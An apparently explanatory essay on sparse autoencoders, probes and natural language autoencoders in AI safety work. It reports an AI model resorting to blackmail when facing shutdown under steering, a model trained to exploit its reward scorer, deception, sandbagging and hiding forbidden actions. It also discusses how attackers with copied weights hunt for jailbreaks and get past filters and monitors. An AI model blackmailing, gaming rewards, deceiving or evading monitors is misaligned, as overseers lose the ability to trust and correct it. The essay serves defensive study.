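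They also describe several latents that seemed to be about desperation. Only one of them, when boosted, made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test where it faced being shut down. The others seemed to be about discussing desperation. A defender who picked a latent to monitor by its label could easily have chosen one of those.

Even a latent that affects the model's output may not have the same effect in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed latents from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the model's logits changed. The latents came from three types of SAE and were involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, only 25 pushed the logits in one consistent direction.

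Latents can also matter for a task without favouring any particular answer. In one task, the model had to learn arbitrary labels for pairs of words from examples in the prompt. Removing nine latents from a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active ones left it at 93.6% on average. The first nine apparently help the model look up whichever label the prompt specifies. Hoang and colleagues studied only one layer of a small model, and many latents didn't fit any of their categories.

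Predicting the effects of an edit without running the model is harder still. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases. A better method of predicting those changes cut the typical error from 0.739 to 0.121 in one pair of SAEs. But in a grammar test, it predicted the model's output less accurately than the standard method did, so predicting how one latent affects others accurately doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of what the model will do.

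### From an internal edit to a text input

Someone using a deployed service can send text but can't edit activations. An edit on a private copy shows how the model can behave in a particular internal state. The attacker would still need text that produces the same behaviour.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any text can put a model in exactly the state that steering creates. If a model has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and accepts at most $K$ of them, the number of possible inputs is

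$$\sum_{n=1}^{K} V^n$$

The number of possible input texts is enormous but finite, so the activations that text can produce are separate points in a continuous space. Steering moves an activation off one of these points, and text could produce the steered activation only if it landed exactly on another. Mishra and colleagues prove that the probability of this is zero under assumptions that fit many standard models. Even if someone designed an edit to match another input at one token, the match would almost surely fail at the next.

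The result is weaker than it sounds, because the same argument implies that even an edit too small to change any answer would almost surely lead to a state that no text can reach. An attacker needs only similar behaviour, which doesn't require an identical activation. Mishra and colleagues don't establish how close text could get to a steered state, and their proof doesn't account for rounding in real computers.

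Their experiments are more informative about what happens in practice, though they cover only three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that recovers an input from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers used the nearest available tokens instead, they mostly got the original input back, and the model responded to it normally. That search considered only inputs of the original length, but several broader searches also failed to reproduce the steered states.

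Some other inputs produced behaviour similar to the steered behaviour, but their activations were farther from the steered state than those of the original input. Text and steering can therefore lead to similar behaviour through different activations. So failing to find text that matches a steered state does not guarantee that the deployed model is safe.

Successful steering also does not show that the model is vulnerable to text. Mishra and colleagues tried steering and one text-based test on seven open models with 572 harmful requests. Six models usually stopped refusing under either method. The seventh, which had extra safety training, refused every request under the text-based test, but steering overcame its refusals 91% of the time.

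Every working latent fires on some text, but that text may not change the model's output much. In Arad and colleagues' sample, the latents that clearly reflected their input rarely had a strong effect on the output. Steering can also use strengths that text is unlikely to produce. To calculate the output score, Arad and colleagues increase a latent by ten times the strength of the most active latent at that moment. Text that activates the same latent at a normal strength might have no visible effect on the answer.

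An attacker with a private copy of the model can skip these questions and test text on it directly. An input can work on the copy even if no latent explains it. The dictionary might suggest a topic to investigate, as it did for the AI agent that examined a model with hidden views on AI regulation, but the attacker still has to turn that suggestion into an actual input.

### Differences between the copy and the service

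Text that works on the copied weights may fail on the deployed service. Developers update their models, and further training can remove a weak point even if nobody knew about it. Suppose a developer releases four updates in a year, and each has a 30% chance of removing a given weak point. The chance that the weak point survives all four is $0.7^4$, or about 24%.

A service can also include separate filters that check what users send and what the model writes. These filters may be models whose weights the attacker doesn't have, so testing an input on the copy doesn't show whether it would get past them. If filters blocked 80% of the inputs that exploit surviving weak points, about 5% of the attacker's original findings would still work after the year of updates.

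Both percentages are invented for illustration, and the real ones could be much higher or lower. Filters may miss the same unusual inputs that the main model handles badly. An update, a new tool or a change in the developer's standing instructions to the model can also introduce a weak point that the copy never had, which the attacker could not find even by studying the copy perfectly.

The developer has the current weights and can test the whole service. With an open model, an attacker may have the same weights as the company running it, but that company may have trained the model further or added its own filters. Both sides would then need to check whether a public dictionary still fits the deployed model.

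## Detecting harmful intent: dictionaries against linear probes

A dictionary with gaps, silent latents and poor labels might still be good enough for practical work. One way to find out is to compare it with other tools on the same task. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that latents did worse than a linear probe on the activations at detecting harmful requests.

A developer wants to recognise harmful requests however users phrase them, and an attacker wants to know which harmful requests the model misses. Both would expect a good dictionary to have an entry for harmful intent.

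### The design of DeepMind's test

Smith and colleagues had put a lot of work into SAEs without a good way to measure their quality. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems, such as detecting whether a model is deceiving people, SAEs should already help with some easier task.

They expected SAEs to do better on data that differed from the training examples. A probe can learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in one dataset but not elsewhere. For example, the harmful requests in a dataset might happen to be longer than the harmless ones. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B can easily learn such patterns because it has 3,584 weights, one for each number in the activation, whereas a sparse probe on 20 latents has only 20. If the latents matched meaningful concepts, a sparse probe would probably select the ones that really indicate harm.

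The researchers used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 similar examples for validation, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from other sources. An example counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would comply. To make the task harder, they included disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that contained alarming text. The out-of-distribution examples used types of disguise and harmless task that did not appear in training.

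They scored each probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### What the dictionary lost

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 out of distribution, where it ranked about one in a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless examples in the wrong order. Smith and colleagues had not expected it to do so well on such a complex concept.

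Single latents did much worse than the linear probe, and none could properly separate even the training examples. Sparse probes that combined five or more latents came close to the linear probe on in-distribution data, and with about 20 latents they fitted the training set. But they did distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Two different ways of choosing the latents gave similar results.

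The dictionaries may have been at a disadvantage because Google had trained them on general text formatted as user prompts instead of on real conversations with the model. Training on conversations closed about half of the gap to the linear probe, and it made little difference whether the researchers trained a new dictionary or continued training an old one.

Adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's training data had no significant effect. If the dictionary lacked a latent for harmful intent only because harmful requests were rare in its training text, adding them should have helped. The results were noisy, though, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

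Another experiment tested whether the reconstruction preserves what the linear probe needs. Since $x = \hat{x} + e$, a probe with weights $w$ gets its score from two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

A probe that sees only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ has to do without the contribution of the reconstruction error, $w \cdot e$. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on reconstructions and measured how much performance they lost compared with probes on the original activations:

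| Dictionary | Loss on training examples | Loss on similar new examples | Loss out of distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After training on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 from 0.999 means that the probe gets about 49 pairs in a thousand wrong instead of one. The loss on similar new examples is more than 20 times smaller. The reconstruction evidently keeps enough information for the probe to recognise familiar kinds of harmful request, but loses some of what the probe needs for unfamiliar ones. Someone who checked the dictionary only on familiar requests would hardly notice the missing information.

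### Why the latents did worse

Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary.
- It may be a simple combination, but the SAE may have learned distorted versions of the concepts involved.
- The dictionary may lack some of the directions, so that a sparse probe has to approximate them with other latents.
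- The dictionary may represent spurious patterns as cleanly as meaningful ones, which would give a sparse probe no reason to prefer the meaningful ones.

They guess that several of these explanations are true. Better training might fix distorted or missing latents, but it would not help if harmful intent has no compact description in any dictionary. That would be a serious problem, because people want to use the method for exactly such concepts. Vague labels alone are an unlikely explanation. People may disagree about what counts as harmful, but the linear probe learned the labels and applied them correctly to new data.

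If spurious patterns were the main problem, people could look through the latents and remove the suspicious ones. The team had in effect already done this by using the latents to find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. That cleaning helped the linear probe too, so the comparison probably makes SAEs look slightly less useful than they were.

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested that the dictionary might contain the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one used in the labels. If so, a latent that matched the model's concept perfectly would predict people's labels less well than a probe trained on those labels. The commenter proposed testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as refusal.

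That would be a better test for someone looking for weak points. If a model's concept of harm differs from its developer's, some of the weak points are likely to be requests that the developer considers harmful but the model does not. A linear probe trained on the developer's labels could classify those requests correctly without showing that the model treats them differently from harmless ones.

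After this study, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of the harmful-intent results. Other groups had also found that SAEs did poorly at steering and at removing knowledge from a model, and problems such as absorption were becoming clearer. The successes tended to involve simple concepts, such as whether a piece of code is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). Smith and colleagues thought researchers had probably invested too much in SAEs, but still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025.

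### A wider test on 113 tasks

Harmful intent could have been an unlucky concept to test. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with other methods on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page and whether one sentence logically follows from another. The study isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

Most of the results come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the main ones also held for Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The alternatives, which all used the original activations, were a linear probe, a linear probe on the main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour method, decision trees and small neural networks.

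The researchers asked how much someone would gain by adding SAE probes to these five methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and then measured its AUROC on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options:

$$\text{gain} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{with SAE probes}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{without}}$$

Choosing the SAE on validation data matters because, when many SAEs are tried, the highest test score is likely to be inflated by chance. Suppose eight SAE probes all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each test result varies independently by about 0.02. The best of the eight will score about 0.93 on average and appear to beat a baseline whose true score is 0.92.

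With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were the best choice on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected this, since the SAE discards some information. They thought latents would be more helpful in four difficult conditions:

- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Imbalanced data, with one class making up as little as 5% of the examples.
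- Corrupted data, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Shifted data, where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. When data was scarce or imbalanced, they sometimes did best in validation on up to 40 tasks, but choosing them for those tasks did not improve results overall. Validation examples would have been misleading for corrupted and shifted data, so the researchers compared SAE probes directly with linear probes. Linear probes did better on average in both conditions.

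The shifted tasks also provide evidence about DeepMind's four explanations. The "living rooms" latent that did not fire on French text fell from an AUROC of 0.99 on the original examples to 0.64 on the shifted ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the eight main latents for three tasks by how relevant their labels were. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, which was little compared with the losses caused by the shift. So spurious latents were part of the problem, but the relevant latents also failed on the new data.

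A few months earlier, the same researchers had found in tests on about 60 tasks that SAE probes helped when data was scarce or the labels were unreliable. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* calls the later results "substantially more negative" and reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a stronger baseline.

The comparison may still slightly favour the linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines worked best there. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* pointed out that a concept might have a few clean latents at some other layer. A linear probe could still work at an unsuitable layer by combining many weak signals, but a sparse probe could not. The person who replied accepted the point in principle but doubted that it made a big difference.

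### Studies in which SAEs did better

Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAEs in a classifier that detects misuse of biology. They max-pooled the latents, taking each one's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, so the classifier could use information from every token. For comparison, they also max-pooled each number in the original activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this was a weak baseline, because the individual numbers in an activation usually have no meaning on their own. Suppose a feature has the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ in two dimensions, and a prompt has two tokens with activations $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The feature is strongly present on the first token, but taking the maximum of each coordinate across the tokens gives $(1, 1)$, which is at right angles to the feature's direction, so the signal is lost. A latent for the feature would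 have strengths of about 1.4 and 0 on the two tokens, and taking the maximum of these preserves the signal.

Their stronger baseline learns which tokens to pay attention to. It uses one vector, $q$, to decide how much weight each token gets and another, $v$, to score the tokens:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. On 60 of the tasks, max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines could include this attention probe. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have Anthropic's biology data, so SAEs may really have been better on that task.

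Gallifant and colleagues also found that SAE classifiers did better on a set of tasks, some of them safety-related. They used the whole dictionary instead of a few latents, but compared it only with probes that read the last token. In their 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, since both studies tried it. The studies also chose features differently and used different baselines, models and classifiers. To find the cause, someone would have to hold the model, data and tuning effort fixed and vary the other choices one at a time.

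The best evidence for SAE probes comes from a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the developers trained it on artificial messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes missed less personal data in real messages than any of the probes on original activations, including attention probes. Rakuten then put the SAE probes into use.

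Goodfire was surprised by this result and suggests several reasons why it differs from earlier studies. The shift from artificial to real messages may have been larger than those in the earlier studies. The dictionary was fairly narrow, with 32,768 latents, which may have reduced feature splitting. The probes also classified single tokens, and much of the text was in Japanese. On English text alone, the SAE probes did worse than probes on the original activations.

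Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it also reports that a smaller language model, which the developers had trained specifically for the task, found as many exact matches as the SAE probes and more partial ones. The concept probably also suits SAEs better than harmful intent does, because a phone number is visible in a few tokens, while the harmfulness of a request can depend on how all its parts fit together.

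### Linear probes outside familiar data

Linear probes do not typically reach DeepMind's AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar data, and deception is harder for them to detect. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. But in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that linear probes transferred unevenly between four of Apollo's datasets.

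A probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B to detect deception in role-play had an AUROC of 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and only 0.606 on one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. Probes trained on examples from these three datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain the necessary information, but the direction learned from role-play worked poorly outside it.

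Yoo and Skapars then tried to improve the probe using descriptions of the directions in its input. They split the role-play activations into 100 principal components, the main directions along which the activations vary. A language model described each component from examples and judged whether it would still indicate deception in other settings. A new probe that used only the 19 best-rated components raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Descriptions of directions can therefore help a probe generalise, although these directions came from a much simpler method than an SAE.

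A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks prompts, but using it as an alarm requires a threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, linear probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

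Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 500 only sound harmful. At those rates, the probe would raise 145 to 210 false alarms on the second group, more than the number of harmful requests. The same study suggests that developers may be able to keep using a probe after updating their model. Probes trained on a base model kept about the same AUROC on two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model, even though the direction for harmful requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

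Classifiers built on SAE latents also have problems with unfamiliar prompts. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) presented the same requests with different surrounding text and formatting. These changes shifted the latents more than small edits to wording or punctuation did in all 27 dictionaries they tested. Mei and Ma also trained safety classifiers on the latents of two models. The latents with the most consistent shifts changed the classifiers' scores 11 to 17 times as much as other latents with similar weights. So the largest weights in a classifier are a poor predictor of when it will fail.

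*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. A linear probe can fail this way with only three concepts in two dimensions. Suppose the concepts' directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are spaced 120 degrees apart, so that they add up to zero. The training data contains concepts 1 and 2 together, which gives the activation $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$, and concepts 2 and 3 together, which gives $-d_1$.

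A probe for concept 1 can separate these two activations with the weights $w = d_1 - d_3$, which score them 1.5 and −1.5. If concepts 1 and 3 then occur together for the first time, the activation is $-d_2$ and its score is exactly 0, halfway between yes and no. Someone who knew the three directions could still tell that concept 1 is present by searching for the fewest concepts that add up to the activation, which are 1 and 3.

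This search is sparse coding, the method Choi and colleagues used in place of an SAE's encoder. In a toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, sparse coding recovered the concepts on a held-out combination where an SAE failed, even though the SAE's training had included the right answers. A good dictionary could in principle handle new combinations better than a linear probe, but someone would first have to learn the right directions.

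### Would a perfect dictionary have won?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to treating DeepMind's results as a test of how well SAEs decompose activations. He argued that even if an SAE perfectly decomposed activations into understandable concepts, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than linear probes. In his view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts.

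Suppose a perfect dictionary has a separate latent for each of 200 kinds of harm, and the training examples cover 20 of them. A sparse probe with those 20 latents can classify every training example correctly and still miss the other 180 kinds. A linear probe would do better if the directions for different harms shared a component.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that SAEs ought to be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with SAE probes that were slightly worse than linear probes, but the gap was larger than that. He took this as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He also said that many results together had changed his mind.

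Marks accepted that poor reconstruction and unclear latents count against SAEs in particular. But he thought that when a simple method beats an SAE at a task, this often counts against interpretability in general. He didn't regard a linear probe as an interpretability method if it was used only as a classifier and its direction was never examined. He suggested a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may rely on. Yoo and Skapars did something similar with principal components, though a language model did the judging.

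Marks's objection matters for predicting whether better SAEs would close the gap, but it matters less to someone who wants to look up harmful intent in the dictionaries that DeepMind tested. Harmful intent could be read almost perfectly from the activations, yet no single latent captured it, and small groups of latents captured it only for familiar kinds of request. Whichever explanation is right, a concept that is easy to read from a model's activations may have no clean entry in its dictionary. A developer could be monitoring such a concept with a linear probe whose direction matches none of the latents. But the probe, like a latent, may read information that the model doesn't use when it responds.

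These comparisons measure only how well people can detect a concept they already have in mind. In the same exchange, Tom McGrath of Goodfire argued that unsupervised methods, which need no labels, are the only way to learn something new. Nanda agreed that finding unexpected things remained a promising use for SAEs. Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unexpected things. He sees more value in overseeing a model's thinking when people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. For instance, it may be hard to find examples that show whether a model is saying what it believes or what people want to hear.

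Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the target is known, and using an SAE when a reusable list of features could help with discovery. A test of discovery would have to hide the target from the person searching, as AuditBench did with its planted behaviours. The dictionary lost to a linear probe on harmful intent, but neither a loss nor a win there would show how well it finds weak points that nobody has labelled.

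## What incomplete dictionaries have found, and what that is worth to attackers and defenders

A dictionary can miss much of what a model represents and still help someone find a problem. Smith and colleagues got poor results with SAEs on harmful intent but still expected them to be useful for investigating mysterious failures in models. In the successes so far, though, researchers have usually had other information too, such as the training data or an earlier version of the model.

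### Hidden objectives and flawed datasets

Smith and colleagues cited an Anthropic experiment as an example. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke odd behaviour and analysis of the training data. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not find it.

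The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the dictionary contributed. Searching the training data by meaning, which needs no SAE, also worked. A thief with only the weights would have no training data to search.

Smith and colleagues themselves made a smaller discovery, that their harmful and harmless requests were formatted differently. The requests came from two public collections that differed in details such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. Sparse probes exposed these differences quickly because the researchers could look up what each chosen latent responded to. They think they could plausibly have found them without SAEs, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that simpler methods could work about as well.

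### The personas behind emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

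To find the cause, they used a dictionary with 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 questions that tend to bring out the behaviour, and kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most after retraining. They then boosted each of these in the original model and selected the 10 that produced the most misalignment while the answers stayed coherent. Suppressing these 10 in the retrained models reduced the misalignment.

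The most powerful of the 10 latents fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. These patterns suggest an explanation for emergent misalignment. GPT-4o probably learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

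The toxic persona latent also served as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, the latent became substantially more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared in the tests at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive on other tests.

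Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them progress faster than simpler methods did, although they didn't run a timed comparison. They call their case a "relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had questions that triggered it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

They removed one of these advantages by ranking the latents on the training examples instead of the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. But testing whether a latent causes a behaviour requires knowing which behaviour to measure.

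Outsiders can often get both the original and the retrained version of an open model, and Chen and Arditi (2025) looked for similar features in such models in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*. Wang and colleagues didn't need a dictionary to repair a model that had become misaligned through insecure code. They trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%.

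### A jailbreak defence that ignored the labels

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used public dictionaries to defend four open models against 13 known jailbreaks.

They compared each harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak, looking only at the words of the request itself. For latent $f$ and pair $i$, they calculated

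$$d_f^{(i)} = \bar{z}_f^{\,\text{plain}} - \bar{z}_f^{\,\text{jailbreak}}$$

where each term on the right is the latent's average strength over those words. They used a statistical test to discard latents whose changes could be due to chance, and ranked the rest by

$$R_f = \frac{|\text{median}(d_f)|}{\text{std}(d_f) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A latent therefore ranks highly if jailbreaks change it by a large and consistent amount, in either direction. The defence shifts the top latents back by their average change while the model runs, and keeps the reconstruction error in place. Since the shift is always the same, it amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activation. The deployed model therefore doesn't have to run the SAE at all.

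The researchers built the defence from five jailbreaks and tested it on those and eight others. The hardest to defend against was PAIR, in which another language model revises the prompt based on the target's answers. The table shows safety scores under PAIR. A score of 1 means the model gave no harmful help. For the two steering methods, the researchers chose the safest setting that lowered none of the scores for general knowledge, instruction following and fluency by more than 25 percentage points.

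| Model | No defence | Steering without an SAE | Steering with an SAE | Filter on prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.220 | 0.484 | 0.675 | 0.391 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.194 | 0.224 | 0.341 | 0.385 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.667 | 0.360 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.173 | 0.275 | 0.629 | 0.394 |

The method without an SAE is a form of difference in means, which had beaten SAEs in earlier steering tests, but here the SAE did better on all four models. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier studies failed because they used only a few latents and trusted the labels too much. Their defence often needed tens or hundreds of latents, which they chose without using the labels.

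But a loss of up to 25 points is large. When the loss was limited to 10 points, SAE steering scored between 0.252 and 0.364, which was worse than the filter on every model. The filter, OpenAI's moderation service, doesn't change the model, so it didn't lower its scores on the three measures. But those measures wouldn't show how often the filter blocked harmless requests. A developer could also use both defences together.

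Assogba and colleagues tried 13 dictionaries with different levels of sparsity. Neither L0 nor unexplained variance, the usual measures of dictionary quality, reliably predicted how well the defence worked.

They then looked at the labels of the top 25 latents for Llama 3.1 8B. The highest-ranked latent had a label about freedom of speech and assembly, which is at least loosely related to refusing requests. Others in the top six had labels about web links, musicians, healthy drinks and Java code. Someone searching the dictionary for dangerous topics would probably have missed most of them.

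All 25 latents were weaker when the request was inside a jailbreak, and only six fired at all. The top latent's average strength fell from 11.9 to 2.7. Assogba and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that are active in the plain request. If so, a list of the latents that fire on a jailbreak may contain no sign of the weakness. A person would have to compare that list with the latents that fire on the plain request to see which had stopped firing.

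The ranking allowed latents to rise as well as fall, so the method didn't force this result. But it left out latents that fire only on the surrounding text of the jailbreak. The Llama dictionary is a TopK SAE, so other features could have pushed some latents below the cutoff even though the model still had the information. The researchers inspected the top latents for only one of the four models.

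OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the persona study, reports that some features work against the misbehaviour, which suggests also looking for latents whose activity has dropped. Wang and colleagues had ranked latents by how much their activity increased, so any latent that training had silenced would have been near the bottom of their list.

### From dictionaries to written descriptions

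Anthropic's researchers use SAEs to look for the features involved in conversations where a model has behaved worryingly. They can then use those features to monitor other conversations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes two practical problems: even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of them concern things like syntax that have no bearing on safety.

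One possible remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and train an SAE on the averages. If a reply has 1,000 tokens and 100 latents fire on each, an ordinary SAE produces 100,000 activations to read, while the averaged version produces 100. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest latents in an ordinary SAE were about arithmetic and digits, while the strongest latent in the averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

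In preliminary tests, another language model judged the averaged latents' description of a turn more complete 77% of the time. But the averaged latents were less useful for picking out a particular turn from a group of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary latents. Averaging therefore helps show what a conversation was about, but it can lose the details that identify a specific input.

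In December 2026, Lindsey gave several reasons for the Anthropic team's move towards work with nearer-term safety benefits. Models have become better at solving tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

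Lindsey reports that completely explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation $h$ into a written description $t$. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training lowers the error

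$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(t)\|_2^2$$

where $R(t)$ is the rebuilt activation. An SAE can describe an activation only with entries from its dictionary, whereas an NLA can write anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention unpredictable gaps in what SAEs cover as one reason to want an alternative. NLAs leave something out too, since their explained variance is only about 0.6 to 0.8.

NLAs helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model began to write in it, as if the model had classed the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

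Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating the model with a hidden objective from Anthropic's 2025 experiment. These agents found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more effectively than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without the training data. This result matters more to a thief than the earlier one, because a thief may have only the weights.

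NLA descriptions often contain invented details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they were about the general theme rather than details, or when they appeared on several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to suggest explanations, which they then check by other means.

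*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that a good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation truthfully. Suppose the first copy always wrote "Paris" for activations about London and vice versa. The second copy could learn to swap them back and reconstruct the activations perfectly.

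Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction. This is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but the test would miss the swapped cities, because a paraphrase would keep them. Subtler errors seem more plausible than such a swap, which is unlikely in practice because training starts from accurate summaries of text and discourages large changes in how the descriptions are written.

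Šekrst and Geld apply their criticism to descriptions of a model as believing it is being tested. These descriptions are more common in tests than in ordinary use, and become rarer when researchers make the tests more realistic. But the same pattern would appear if the activations represented only that a prompt looked artificial. Someone looking for weak points could likewise be misled by a description that gives a real pattern the wrong meaning.

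### Finding one weak point or all ten

Suppose a model has $n$ weak points, and someone with a dictionary has a chance $c$ of finding each one, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-c)^n, \qquad P(\text{all}) = c^n$$

If a model has 10 weak points and a dictionary has an independent 30% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 97%, while the chance of finding all 10 is 0.0006%.

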